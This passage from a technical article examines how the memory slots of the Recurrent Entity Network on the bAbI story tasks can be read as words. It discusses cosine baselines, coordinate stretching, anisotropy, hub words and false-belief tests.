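Two other explanations fit less well. The decoder matrix's rows for "kitchen" and "hallway" might point in similar directions, so that any slot close to one is fairly close to the other. But then Daniel's slot, which is much closer to "hallway" than Sandra's, should also score higher on "kitchen", and it scores at most 0.076. Or Sandra's slot might have picked up "kitchen" from sentence 9, when John walked into the kitchen while she was there. But John had also joined Mary in the hallway in sentence 6, and after she left, her slot scored at most 0.034 on "hallway".

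Mary's score is also evidence against the idea that old locations generally remain visible. Three people changed rooms after the story first placed them, and only Sandra has an old room among her two nearest words. John had been in both the bedroom and the hallway, but neither can score above 0.027 in his slot. Sandra was the last of the three to leave a room, so her trace may have had the least time to fade. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on only three cases. Changing the room in sentence 3 would show whether her second-nearest word changes with it.

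The readout includes "took" and "dropped", which don't occur in the story but are synonyms of words that do: "got", "put down" and "discarded". "Took", like "got", is one of the program's wordings for *get*, and Weston and colleagues list "dropped", "left", "discarded" and "put down" as its wordings for *drop*. "Dropped" appears beside both John and the football, and John did put the football down. The network may have learned what the synonyms have in common and recorded the event.

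The same reading fails for the milk. "Took" appears beside Mary and the milk, although Mary has just discarded it. The verb could refer to her taking the milk at the start, but if a verb may refer to any event in the story, almost any verb will fit. "Dropped" is also the second word for the bedroom, where nobody dropped anything.

Training gives a further reason for doubt. Under Press and Wolf's update rule, training pulls a word's output row towards the network's output vector only when that word is the correct answer, and the answer to a task 2 question is always a room. Training therefore never gave the row for "took" a direction that stands for taking. It only pushed the row away, and only slightly once the network gave "took" a small probability. A wrong room with a high probability gets a much stronger push. This would drive the rooms' rows apart and leave the verbs' rows roughly where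 they started, which could explain why verbs with cosines near zero rank above most of the rooms.

Of the ten second-nearest words, only "kitchen", the one for Sandra, names a room. It is therefore the only one whose output row was fitted to a meaning during training, and the only one worth treating as possible evidence about the memory.

### How much one story can support

The milk story shows that a trained EntNet can end up with a memory in which every person's and object's slot points to the right room, but not how often this happens. Henaff and colleagues don't explain how they chose the story, and it has twelve sentences, about half the average length Liu gives for task 2.

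Even a randomly chosen story would be weak evidence of how often the readout gets all the people and objects right. If it did so in only one story out of twenty, it would still have a 5% chance of getting a random story right, so a single success rules out only rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Counting the six correct slots as separate successes adds little evidence, because they come from the same network reading the same sentences. To show with the same confidence that the readout is completely right in more than 95% of stories, a researcher would need 59 random stories in a row without an error.

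There seems to be no published count of this kind. The closest figure is from Henaff and colleagues, who measured a 3.0% error in the tied, bag-of-words network's answers on task 2. A correct answer about the milk doesn't guarantee that the milk's slot is correct, since the answer may have come from Mary's slot. Task 2 has no questions about where a person is, so the error rate doesn't directly measure whether the four people's slots are correct. Mofakhami and Yavari, who rebuilt the network with tied keys, also report only answer errors.

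Work on related networks has mostly relied on selected examples too. *A Memory Model for Question Answering from Streaming Data* (2023) uses pictures of attention weights to examine a later network with 20 slots. These weights show how strongly each slot responds to each word. One slot specialised in the football, and others seemed to follow entities or their interactions. The pictures show the slots most relevant to particular questions, so they are weak evidence of how common such specialisation is.

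Counting how often the readout gives the correct location would be easy. The bAbI test set has 1,000 questions for each task, the bookkeeping rule gives the true location of every object, and the readout takes a few thousand cosines per story. A useful count would report people and objects separately. It would also distinguish objects that somebody is still carrying from objects left behind, since the milk story has only one clear example of an object left behind. It would cover several training runs, since two networks with the same error rate could arrange their slots differently.

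Even a high count on task 2 would not show how EntNet behaves on other tasks. Aina and colleagues followed the slots of their adapted version through dialogue from *Friends* and found that the contents hardly changed from one word to the next. Switching off the updates during testing did not lower the score. They contrast this with bAbI, where the network has to update its slots to solve the tasks. They suggest that the more powerful language component in their version may have stored the information instead, or that the difference may come from the dialogue task. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of benchmarks and methods, notes that EntNet also performed less well on ProPara, another benchmark that requires tracking a changing world state.

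## Why do some slots hold nothing useful or name the wrong thing?

The network that read the milk story also had slots for four rooms. The words nearest to those slots give no correct information about who or what was in each room.

| Slot | Nearest word | Score of the room's own name | Sentences that mention the room | There at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bedroom | hallway | at most 0.075 | 2 | nobody |
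| garden | garden | 0.281 | 8 | Mary, milk |
| kitchen | kitchen | 0.483 | 3, 9 | John |
| hallway | hallway | 0.475 | 4, 6, 10, 11 | Sandra, Daniel, football |

Three slots return their own names, which would be equally true of any other story, and the bedroom's slot returns the name of a different room. The only person among the second-nearest words is Daniel, who appears beside the kitchen with a score of 0.029, although he never went there.

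Henaff and colleagues' explanation is that task 2 has no questions about who is in a room, but they did not test it. It would explain why the slots don't contain the people in each room, but not why the slots for three rooms return the room's own name and the slot for the fourth doesn't.

### Leftover keys or fresh copies

Each slot starts as a copy of its key, which Henaff and colleagues found to help performance. The kitchen's slot therefore begins the story as the embedding of "kitchen". If the network then writes little to it, "kitchen" may be the nearest word at the end only because the slot started as that word's embedding. Henaff and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but it follows from their equations.

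Suppose each sentence adds a vector of length 1, at right angles to everything already in the slot, through a nearly closed gate of 0.1. Rescaling then multiplies the cosine between slot and key by $1/\sqrt{1+0.1^2} = 0.995$ at every sentence, so it is still 0.94 after twelve sentences. With the gate half open, the factor is 0.894 and the cosine ends at 0.26. So if the gate stays nearly closed, a slot could easily remain close to its key through a story this short.

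It is less certain that the readout would then show the key as a word, because the readout compares the slot with output rows and the key is an input embedding. Training gives some reason to expect a match. To answer "kitchen" when the milk is there, the network has to map the embedding of "kitchen" through $W$ and then $H$ to somewhere close to the "kitchen" row. If $W$ changes the embedding's direction only a little, $H$ should map the key to roughly the same place.

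The bedroom's slot is a problem for this explanation because it also started as a copy of its key, but "bedroom" scores at most 0.075 at the end. The story last mentions the bedroom in sentence 2, and the other rooms in sentence 8 or later. Perhaps each mention writes the room's name again. "John went to the kitchen" matches the kitchen's key, so it should open that slot's gate and add "kitchen" to it, just as it adds "kitchen" to John's slot. If so, "bedroom" was last added to the bedroom's slot ten sentences before the end, and what later sentences added could have outweighed it.

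It is harder to say why the bedroom's slot should read "hallway". The story mentions the hallway more often than any other room, and a slot that takes in a little of every sentence would drift towards it. But the bedroom's slot has the same two nearest words as the football's slot, "hallway" and "dropped", which suggests another cause. Training fitted the shared update matrices to make objects follow the people who carry them, and the only sentence about the bedroom also names John. The bedroom's slot may have picked up a link to John in sentence 2, then been updated when he moved to the hallway in sentence 6, as the slot of an object he was carrying would be. Training would not have corrected this, because no question depended on it.

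The kitchen's slot is evidence against this explanation. Sandra went to the kitchen and later left for the hallway, yet "hallway" scores at most 0.029 in that slot. However, John's arrival in the meantime may have replaced her link.

Two short experiments could separate these possibilities. The first is to read the kitchen's slot before the first sentence. If it already reads "kitchen", its key is enough to produce the word. The second is to change sentence 6 so that John goes to a different room. If the bedroom's slot was tracking John, it should change too.

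### Why training leaves some slots uncorrected

The explanation that Henaff and colleagues give can be made more precise with the formula for answers. A question reads the slots through their weighted average $u = \sum_j p_j h_j$, where $p_j$ is the attention weight of slot $j$. If slot $j$ changes by a small amount $\mathrm{d}h_j$, the average changes by

$$\mathrm{d}u = p_j\,\big[\,\mathrm{d}h_j + (q \cdot \mathrm{d}h_j)(h_j - u)\,\big].$$

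Everything on the right is multiplied by $p_j$, so a slot that gets almost no attention has almost no effect on the answer and gets almost no correction from the answer's error. Slots can't read one another, so the correction can't reach it through another slot. If questions about the milk and the football put little weight on the kitchen's slot, training leaves its content to whatever the shared matrices happen to produce. The attention weights are unpublished, so the claim that the rooms' weights were small is only an assumption.

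Training also doesn't reward the network for storing every fact about an entity that the questions ask about. It rewards storing Mary's location, because she may have the milk, but not the number of rooms she has visited, even though the story contains that information.

*Question Dependent Recurrent Entity Network for Question Answering* shows how much a memory's contents can depend on the question. Its network has the question while it reads the story. When the question was "where is Mary?", the gates opened only at sentences that mentioned Mary. The ordinary EntNet, trained on the same task, also opened its gates for John, Daniel and Sandra, mostly in a separate slot for each. Somebody reading the question-dependent network's slots would probably find nothing about the other three people, although the story gave their locations.

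Storing less information often made the network more accurate. With 1,000 training examples per task, the question-dependent network failed 8 of the 20 bAbI tasks, while the ordinary one failed 15. It did worse on task 2, however, with 67.6% errors against 56.4%. On fill-in-the-blank questions about news articles, it got 62.8% right, against 40.1% for an EntNet that read the same windows of text without the question. So a memory with less in it to read may still be better for answering questions.

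To test the explanation for the empty room slots, a researcher could train EntNet on the same stories with added questions about who is in each room. The sample questions that Weston and colleagues give for the 20 tasks include none of this kind, but their generator tracks the true state and could produce them. If the kitchen's slot then named its occupants, the missing questions would be the cause. If it didn't, the result would be ambiguous, because the network might store "John is in the kitchen" only in John's slot and use that slot to answer questions about both John and the kitchen.

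The missing questions also limit which words the readout can find. As with the verbs, training on task 2 never fitted the output row for "John" to a meaning, so his name might not come up even if the kitchen's slot held information about him.

### What a single word leaves out

Some facts would be missing from the list even if every slot held exactly what it should.

After sentence 8 of the milk story, Mary is in the garden holding the milk. After sentence 12, she has put it down. The right word for the milk's slot is "garden" both times, but if Mary then walks to the kitchen, the milk goes with her in the first case and stays in the garden in the second. To get the milk's next location right, the network needs to track who is carrying it, and a list of rooms can't show that.

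A room can also contain several people. At the end of the story Sandra and Daniel are both in the hallway, so both names would have to be equally close to the hallway's slot, and the reader would need a rule for how many words to read. The bedroom is empty, so its slot would need a word for "nobody". In task 8, where a typical question is "What is Daniel holding?", the answer can be a list, such as milk and football.

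The readout also has no way to show "unknown". Daniel doesn't appear until sentence 11, but his slot has a nearest word from the start because some word always ranks first. Partial knowledge is also hard to read. Task 10 includes sentences like "John is either in the classroom or the playground", and the right answer to whether he is in the classroom is "maybe". A slot could represent this by pointing halfway between the two rooms, but it can also point there just after somebody has moved from one to the other, because rescaling removes the old room gradually. A reader who sees "classroom, playground" can't tell whether the location is uncertain or the person has just moved.

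Past locations have the same problem. Task 3 asks where the apple was before the kitchen, so the network has to store several rooms and their order. Of the 20 tasks, this was the hardest for the main version of EntNet, with a 4.1% error rate. Even if a slot stored the rooms and their order perfectly, the readout would still show a set of rooms with scores, and a higher score doesn't mean a later visit.

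### False beliefs

A character's mistaken belief is harder still, because the memory has to keep an outdated location and connect it with the person who still believes it. Psychologists use the Sally-Anne task to test whether children can do this. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally didn't see the move will expect her to look in the basket.

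Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, turned this into stories in the style of bAbI and tested EntNet on them. In one kind of story, Sally sees the milk move from the fridge to the pantry. In another, she is out of the room when it moves. In a third, she comes back and sees the milk in the pantry, but Anne has gone and doesn't know that Sally knows. Each kind comes with four questions: where the milk was at the beginning, where it really is, where Sally will look for it, and where Anne thinks Sally will look.

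EntNet answered every question correctly when each story contained one such episode. When a story contained several, it averaged 93.67%, below the 95% that Nematzadeh and colleagues required for success. It failed the questions about where the milk was at the beginning, scoring 74% to 76%, but not the questions about beliefs. Nematzadeh and colleagues attributed this to a bias towards recent events.

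A network that answers every belief question correctly may not store beliefs. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019) found in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* that a short list of rules could answer every question without checking who was in the room, because the stories followed fixed templates. For example, the rule for "where will Sally look?" checks whether the word "exited" occurs after the sentence that first places the object. If it does, the rule returns the last location mentioned before the last exit. Otherwise, it returns the latest location.

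Le and colleagues then generated less predictable stories, with extra characters, irrelevant statements and a varying order of events, and asked every question about every story. They compared EntNet with a memory network, which stores the sentences themselves, and a relation network, which compares sentences in pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question | EntNet | Memory network | Relation network |
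|---|---|---|---|
| Where the object is | 100 | 93.39 | 100 |
| Where it was at the beginning | 100 | 98.90 | 99.90 |
| Where a character will look, no false belief | 94.29 | 85.45 | 96.42 |
| Where a character will look, false belief | 54.95 | 12.62 | 10.40 |
| Where one character thinks another will look, no false belief | 85.08 | 82.67 | 95.37 |
| Where one character thinks another will look, false belief | 36.55 | 17.27 | 17.81 |

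EntNet did much better than the others on false beliefs, which Le and colleagues take as a sign that explicitly tracking the world is useful. But its score of 55% is about what it would get by choosing at random between the two places where the object had been. Its perfect scores on the first two questions mean that both places were somewhere in its memory, but it lacked a reliable way to choose between them according to who had seen the move. The perfect scores also support Le and colleagues' explanation that EntNet's trouble with past locations in 2018 came from the length of the stories.

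Neither study examined the words nearest to the slots. For the milk, those words could at most have included "pantry" and "fridge", with nothing to show that one was its true location and the other was where Sally believed it to be.

One remedy is to keep old copies of the memory. Arodi and Cheung (2021), in *Textual Time Travel*, found that their approach improved performance on theory-of-mind tests, particularly on false beliefs. According to the survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), the system saves its memory at every step and answers each question from the copy for the relevant step. It assumes that characters know only about things in their current location and believe the latest thing they learned. Someone reading EntNet's slots could do much the same by hand, as long as they kept a separate record of when Sally was in the room. If the milk's slot is correct, its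 nearest word when she leaves is where she will look when she returns.

Language models now solve the classic version of the task, and Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) traced part of how they do it in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers. They swapped the outputs of single attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, from one version of a story to another. One group of heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether the character's belief still matched the world. A later group fetched the answer from the text. Largely the same heads handled outdated photographs and Python code, where `b = a.copy()` keeps the old value after `a` changes and `b = a` does not.

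When Sahin and colleagues removed the mismatch signal from false-belief stories, the later heads attended to the object's current location instead of its old one. So the model's answer depends on a signal that selects between two locations, and EntNet seems to have lacked such a signal. The signal works more like a pointer than a place name, so a list of places would miss it in this model too. The ability to track false beliefs is also fragile. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which GPT-4o, now an old model, got only 9% right on stories chosen to be difficult.

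### The readable network was not the most accurate one

Tying the keys gave the slots names, but the error on task 2 was 3.0%, compared with 1.2% with free keys. On 1,000 test questions, that is 30 wrong answers compared with 12, a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, so the choice of test questions alone is unlikely to explain it. Henaff and colleagues may still be right that the change isn't significant, since two training runs of the same network can differ by more than this.

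Across all 20 tasks with the bag-of-words encoder, the tied version failed 8 tasks and averaged 13.7% error, while the free version failed 6 and averaged 10.9%. Most of the difference comes from the tied version's much higher error on task 16, where the network might read that Lily is a swan, Lily is white and Greg is a swan, and then have to give Greg's colour. Free keys may have let the network organise its slots in a way that suits this problem better than one slot per named entity, though nobody seems to have checked this.

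When keys are free, a researcher has to identify the slots from their gates. *Question Dependent Recurrent Entity Network for Question Answering* linked slot 13 to Sandra using a heatmap of a single story from task 1, which the researchers chose partly because it is one of the simplest. They also tried other tasks, but those had too many sentences for them to interpret the heatmaps. The slot numbers would not carry over to another run. Free keys start at random values and all slots follow the same equations, so Sandra could just as well end up in slot 5.

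### Other training runs

Others' reproductions of EntNet show how much results can change from one training run to another. The tied-key network of Mofakhami and Yavari, which got 19.6% of task 2 questions wrong, got 79.6% wrong on task 3, against 9.6% for the tied network of Henaff and colleagues. On task 4, where word order matters, the reproduction got 0.3% wrong, against 33.8% for the original. This is probably because the reproduction used the position-weighted encoder, so the two networks differed in more than their training runs.

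Mofakhami and Yavari also report that tied keys worked much better than random ones. Their random keys stayed fixed, whereas the free keys of Henaff and colleagues changed during training. A random key that never changes matches no entity in particular, so it is a much weaker alternative, and the finding does not necessarily contradict the 2016 result.

siddk, who used random keys, found that training on some tasks never converged and that single runs on others overfitted, meaning that they did well on the training stories and worse on new ones. Multiple runs were probably necessary, siddk concluded.

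Results from the original code also varied a lot between runs. Henaff and colleagues trained five networks on all 20 tasks together, each from a different random starting point, and the error on task 3 averaged 29.3%, with a standard deviation of 26.3 points. Some of those networks must have stored past locations far better than others, although they had the same design and training stories. The slots of the milk story come from one trained network, and a run that learned task 2 less well could have put the milk in the wrong room.

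## What does a cosine score tell us, and when does it mislead?

The nearest word to the milk's slot was "garden", with a cosine of 0.111, and the nearest word to John's slot was "kitchen", with 0.501. Both words were right. The scores alone don't show whether 0.111 is higher than expected by chance, or whether the network stored John's location more firmly than the milk's.

### What luck would produce

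One baseline for judging a cosine score is the cosine between two random vectors. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, show that if the entries of two $d$-dimensional vectors are independent, with mean 0 and equal variance, their cosine roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. The formula fitted almost exactly when they tested it on 10,000 random pairs of 300-dimensional word vectors, after evening out the variance. EntNet's vectors have 100 dimensions, so the standard deviation would be 0.1.

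The readout picks the best match among many words, so its score should be compared with the highest of many random cosines. Task 2 uses only a few dozen words. The highest of 36 random cosines averages about 0.21, and the highest of 150 (the whole bAbI vocabulary) averages about 0.26. The four people's scores are far above what chance would produce, but the two objects' scores are not. With 36 words, the best match for a random direction would beat the milk's 0.111 about 99% of the time and the football's 0.135 about 96% of the time.

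However, the second-nearest words show that this random baseline doesn't fit the network. The second-highest of 36 random cosines should be about 0.17, close behind the highest. For the milk, the second-highest cosine was 0.011, and a value that low would occur by chance about once in 100 million tries. For the football, it was 0.056, which would occur about once in 13,000 tries.

Training is the likely reason. Only rooms are correct answers in task 2, so training pushes the rows of all other words away from the network's output vectors. It also adjusts $H$, which can turn the output vectors away from those rows. If neither the rows nor the output vectors had moved much, a few verbs or names would have scored about 0.2 by chance.

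The two printed scores don't show how far "garden" stands out from the other words. Its score of 0.111 is far above the others if they are all close to zero, but much less remarkable if they range from −0.4 to 0.011. Printing the scores of all the words would show how they are distributed.

### Why scores from different slots are hard to compare

The square of a cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other's direction. "Garden" accounts for 1.2% of the squared length of the milk's output vector, and "kitchen" for 25% of John's. The rest of the milk's vector may hold other facts, such as who is carrying the milk, or it may hold nothing the decoder can use.

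A decoder with 36 rows can respond to at most 36 of the 100 dimensions. Anything a slot adds in the other 64 makes $\phi(Hh_j)$ longer and shrinks all its cosines toward zero by the same factor. This doesn't change the order of the words, or the network's answer if $\phi$ is the identity. A slot can therefore have a low score even though it stores a location well.

A high-scoring match can also be wrong. The bedroom's slot scored 0.367 on "hallway", more than three times the milk's score for the right room and almost as high as Sandra's. A cutoff of 0.3 would have rejected the matches for both objects and accepted the bedroom's.

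### Baselines that keep the trained geometry

Shuffling the stories would give a better baseline, because it leaves the trained matrices as they are and removes only the connection between the slots and the story. A researcher would run the network on the 1,000 test stories for task 2 and find the room nearest to each object's slot. They would compare these rooms with the true locations in the same story, and then with the true locations in another story chosen at random. The second comparison should match about one time in six, since there are six rooms. If the first matches much more often, the slots contain information about their own stories.

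The same data would also give a baseline for a single score. We could rank the 0.111 for "garden" among the scores between the milk's slot and "garden" in stories where the milk is somewhere else. If 20% of those scores were higher, 0.111 would be weak evidence, no matter how it compared with the scores for random vectors.

The slots before the first sentence are a useful second baseline, because they show which words the keys produce without any story. Random vectors of length 1, run through the trained $H$ and $R$, show which words the output stage favours in general. A completely untrained network would be less informative, because Henaff and colleagues start almost all of the weights at random values with mean zero, so its cosines would just reproduce the standard deviation of 0.1.

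Beating the shuffled baseline doesn't show how the information got into the slot, because a network that stored only the last room mentioned with Mary would also beat it.

### How stretching the coordinates changes the nearest word

Even when baselines show that a cosine score contains information, two networks that give identical answers can have different nearest words.

Let $z$ be the output vector computed from a slot and $r$ a word's row in the decoder matrix. Take a diagonal matrix $D$, which multiplies each coordinate by its own positive number. If we replace $z$ with $Dz$ and $r$ with $D^{-1}r$, every coordinate that grows in one vector shrinks by the same factor in the other, so

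$$(Dz)\cdot(D^{-1}r) = \sum_i d_i z_i\,\frac{r_i}{d_i} = z \cdot r .$$

The dot product stays the same for every word, but the lengths of the vectors change, and so do the cosines. Suppose $z = (1, 1)$ and two words have rows $a = (2, 0)$ and $b = (1, 0.9)$. The table shows what happens when $D$ doubles the first coordinate of $z$ and halves the second. The last line of the table shows the effect of adding $(0, 3)$ to both $a$ and $b$ while leaving $z$ unchanged.

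| | $z$ | $a$ | $b$ | Dot products with $a$, $b$ | Cosines with $a$, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0.9) | 2, 1.9 | 0.71, 1.00 |
| Stretched | (2, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1.8) | 2, 1.9 | 0.97, 0.49 |
| Shifted | (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (1, 3.9) | 5, 4.9 | 0.98, 0.86 |

By cosine, the nearest word is $b$ in the original version and $a$ in the other two. By dot product, it is always $a$.

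The shift raises both dot products by 3. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities don't change either. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, only two kinds of change leave softmax probabilities the same: applying an invertible matrix to the rows and undoing it in the internal vectors, and adding the same shift to every row. The matrix can mix coordinates as well as stretch them.

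Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out the consequences for recommender systems. Their models give each user and item a vector and predict the user's choices from the dot product of the two. Whether the cosines mean anything depends on how training penalises large weights. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two matrices of vectors, any stretch $D$ gives an equally good solution. In one special case, they could choose $D$ so that every item had a cosine of zero with every other item. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as with ordinary weight decay, only rotations remain, and these don't affect cosines. The cosines are then unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity.

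They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items that belonged to five known groups. Three reasonable choices of $D$ produced very different similarities between the items, although the models made the same predictions.

Comparing a slot with a word is like comparing a user with an item, which stretching distorts less than a comparison of two items. The dot product in the cosine's numerator is fixed, so stretching can change the ranking only through the lengths of the rows. In the example, $a$ shrank from 2 to 1 and $b$ grew from 1.35 to 1.87.

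### Training with vectors of length 1

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from using cosines on vectors trained for dot products. If training keeps the item vectors at length 1, stretching them would break that constraint, so training can't introduce an arbitrary $D$. Rescaling them to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the stretch has already changed their directions. Bouhsine accepts the result for models trained on dot products from Steck and colleagues, who had themselves suggested training on cosines as a remedy.

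The proof in the reply wrongly assumes that a stretch can't preserve the length of every row. Gains in some coordinates can cancel losses in others. For example, the rows $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$ both keep length 1 if we multiply their first coordinate by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and their second by $\sqrt{0.5}$. This error doesn't affect which words are nearest, because if all the rows have length 1 before and after the stretch, cosines rank the words in the same order as the dot products, which haven't changed.

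EntNet doesn't meet Bouhsine's condition. It keeps its slots at length 1, but the readout compares the rows of $R$ with $\phi(Hh_j)$, and neither has a fixed length. Henaff and colleagues also don't list a weight penalty among their training settings.

The question vector restricts stretching in EntNet. The network computes $R\,\phi(q + Hu)$, so a stretch that changes $Hu$ normally has to change $q$ in the same way. But $q$ also sets the attention weights through its dot products with the slots. To preserve those weights, the slots would have to shrink in any direction where $q$ grew, and most such changes would alter the slots' lengths, which are fixed.

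Task 2 weakens this restriction because its three objects allow only three different questions. If $\phi$ is the identity, $H$ and $R$ can compensate for any stretch that leaves the three question vectors unchanged, so 97 of the 100 dimensions are still free. If $\phi$ is a parametric ReLU with a factor other than 1, it treats each coordinate separately, and this freedom mostly disappears. The shared shift is possible in both cases because it affects only $R$. The order of words by cosine in the milk story could therefore depend partly on where training started.

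*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) treats the result of Steck and colleagues as one case of a general freedom to choose coordinates, and recommends quantities that don't depend on that choice. The difference between two words' dot products with the same output vector is one such quantity. If we compare dot products across the whole vocabulary, a word with a long row can again rank first, but this matters less when we compare only the six rooms. A "where" question may well raise the scores of all six by similar amounts.

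Another approach is to choose the coordinates deliberately. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the "causal inner product" of Park and colleagues, which applies one matrix and one shift to put a language model's internal vectors and word vectors in a shared space. The model's probabilities stay the same, but the cosines depend on the matrix, so their interpretation depends on the reasons for choosing it.

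### A direction that all the words share

The shared shift occurs in practice. In plain gradient descent, the pushes on the wrong words exactly cancel the pull on the right word, so the average of all the rows never moves. But most language models use Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) show in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that Adam takes relatively larger steps for rare words, so the pushes and pull no longer cancel and the average row drifts away from zero.

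In language models of 125 to 760 million parameters trained with standard Adam, the average of all the word vectors was 63% to 82% as long as a typical word vector. Most words therefore had a large component in common, and the cosines between words barely correlated with human ratings of word similarity (0.03 to 0.16). Changing Adam to use the same step size for all words made the average vector nearly vanish and raised the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.58. With standard Adam, the correlations fell with more training, from about 0.15 after 5 billion tokens to at most 0.05 after 20 billion.

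The readout compares word vectors with a memory vector, so a component shared by all the word vectors affects the scores most when the memory vector points along it too. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, found the shared component aligned with the model's internal vector in training runs prone to instability. All the words then have similar cosines with the internal vector, well away from zero.

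Centring corrects this by subtracting the average row from every row before computing the cosines. It is one choice of the shared shift, so it doesn't change the network's probabilities. In the example above, centring changes the cosines for $a$ and $b$ from 0.71 and 1.00 to 0.05 and −0.05, which puts $a$ first, as the dot products do. Centring always makes the cosine and dot-product rankings agree when there are only two words, but they can still differ when there are more.

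Henaff and colleagues trained EntNet on bAbI with Adam, so its average row may have drifted. This doesn't appear to have raised the printed cosines, since every word except "garden" scored 0.011 or less for the milk slot. If the drift affected that slot at all, it probably lowered the score for "garden".

### A few dominant dimensions

A mean vector far from zero and an uneven spread across dimensions are separate problems, although researchers have often measured them together. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) explains that the average cosine between vectors approaches 1 when their mean is far from zero and is 0 after centring, however the vectors are spread around the mean. Centred vectors can still vary much more in some dimensions than in others.

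One large entry can dominate a cosine, even after centring. Suppose vectors have 100 entries with random signs, where the first is +10 or −10 and the rest are +1 or −1. Their mean is zero, so centring does nothing. The cosine between two of them is about 0.5 if their first entries have the same sign and about −0.5 if they don't. For uneven vectors like these, Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest estimating the effective number of dimensions as the inverse of the variance of the cosines. Here it is about 4, and the standard deviation of a chance cosine is 0.5, instead of the 0.1 it would be if all the entries were the same size.

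Something similar may apply to EntNet. A network trained on questions with only six possible answers could use a few dimensions to tell them apart. In that case, a score as high as Daniel's 0.689 might be less exceptional than a comparison with random vectors suggests.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn text into vectors to see how much such unevenness matters for comparing sentences. The best alternative to cosine improved the correlation with the correct similarity ratings by an average of only 0.001 on the ten models with evenly spread vectors, but by 0.055 on the nine uneven ones. Comparing the order of the entries instead of their values gave almost all of that gain, because a single huge entry then can't dominate. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine recovered most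 of what it had lost.

The largest dimension's share of the total variance predicted the gain well, with a correlation of 0.95. Parupudi counts a model as uneven if this share is above 0.01. That threshold doesn't work for EntNet, because each of its 100 dimensions would have a share of exactly 0.01 even if the variance were spread perfectly evenly.

Training on cosines doesn't guarantee an even spread. E5-Mistral, one of the uneven models, was trained with a cosine objective, while multilingual BERT is evenly spread without that training. So even if Bouhsine's remedy removes the arbitrary stretch, a few dimensions can still dominate the scores.

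Two common corrections for this are standardising, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and All-But-The-Top, which removes the directions in which the vectors vary most. Both are riskier than centring when the goal is to find out what a network has stored, because the network uses the dominant dimensions when it computes dot products. Rudman and Eickhoff found that fine-tuning three language models so that their internal vectors varied less evenly across directions tended to improve performance, while making the variation more even usually hurt it. In a decoder trained to choose among six rooms, the directions with the most variance could be the ones that distinguish the rooms, in which case removing them would erase the information the readout is meant to recover.

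### Words that are near everything

Some words, called hubs, can be close to many vectors. A hub can appear at the top of a slot's list whatever the slot contains.

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni looked for hubs in five language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters (*Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, 2025). When they ranked possible next tokens by the models' probabilities, they found many hubs. Every model had at least one token that ranked in the top ten for more than 10,000 of 50,000 text passages. These hubs were common tokens such as "the", "and" and the line break, and they were often good predictions. On one set of passages, Pythia was right 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28% when it wasn't.

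When Nielsen and colleagues compared the words' output rows with one another by distance, the hubs were very different. Most were junk, such as long runs of spaces in Pythia and the placeholder "madeupword0000" in OPT. Using distances between vectors of length 1, which rank neighbours exactly as cosines do, they again found many hubs in every model except OLMo.

The nearest-word readout falls between these two cases because it compares an internal vector with output rows, as the model does, but uses cosines. Nielsen and colleagues didn't test this combination, so their results don't show which kind of hub it would produce. Frequency can distort cosines in other ways. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022), Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that cosines between BERT's vectors understate the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgements.

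"Hallway" may be a hub in EntNet's table, where it is the nearest word to five of the ten slots, including the bedroom's. But it was also the right answer for three of those slots and the most frequently mentioned room in the story, so one story can't show whether it is a hub. A researcher could compare how often "hallway" is the nearest word with how often it is correct over many stories.

Researchers have published several corrections for hubs. A simple one subtracts each word's average score for the same slot over many stories. A score of 0.135 for "hallway" in the football's slot is almost no evidence about this particular story if the word averages 0.12 there, and much stronger evidence if it averages −0.10. But in a language model, this kind of correction could also remove the common words that Nielsen and colleagues found to be good predictions.

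### Reporting the margin

The gap between the top two scores is more informative than the top score alone. For the milk, "garden" scored at least 0.100 higher than every other room, and for the football, "hallway" scored at least 0.079 higher. If the gap were small, a slight change in the row lengths or the average row could put another room first.

A large gap doesn't make the word correct. In the bedroom's slot, "hallway" led by 0.292, more than it did in Sandra's slot, where it was correct. We have to compare the gap with those in stories where we know the true location.

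Differences in dot products would be better still, because neither stretching nor shifting changes them, and they convert directly into odds. A difference of 3 between two rooms' dot products makes the first room $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as the second, if the question favours neither room, $\phi$ is the identity and all the attention is on one slot. Henaff and colleagues report neither the dot products nor the lengths needed to compute them, so the odds for the milk can't be recovered from their table.

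## How are the hidden states of language models read as words today?

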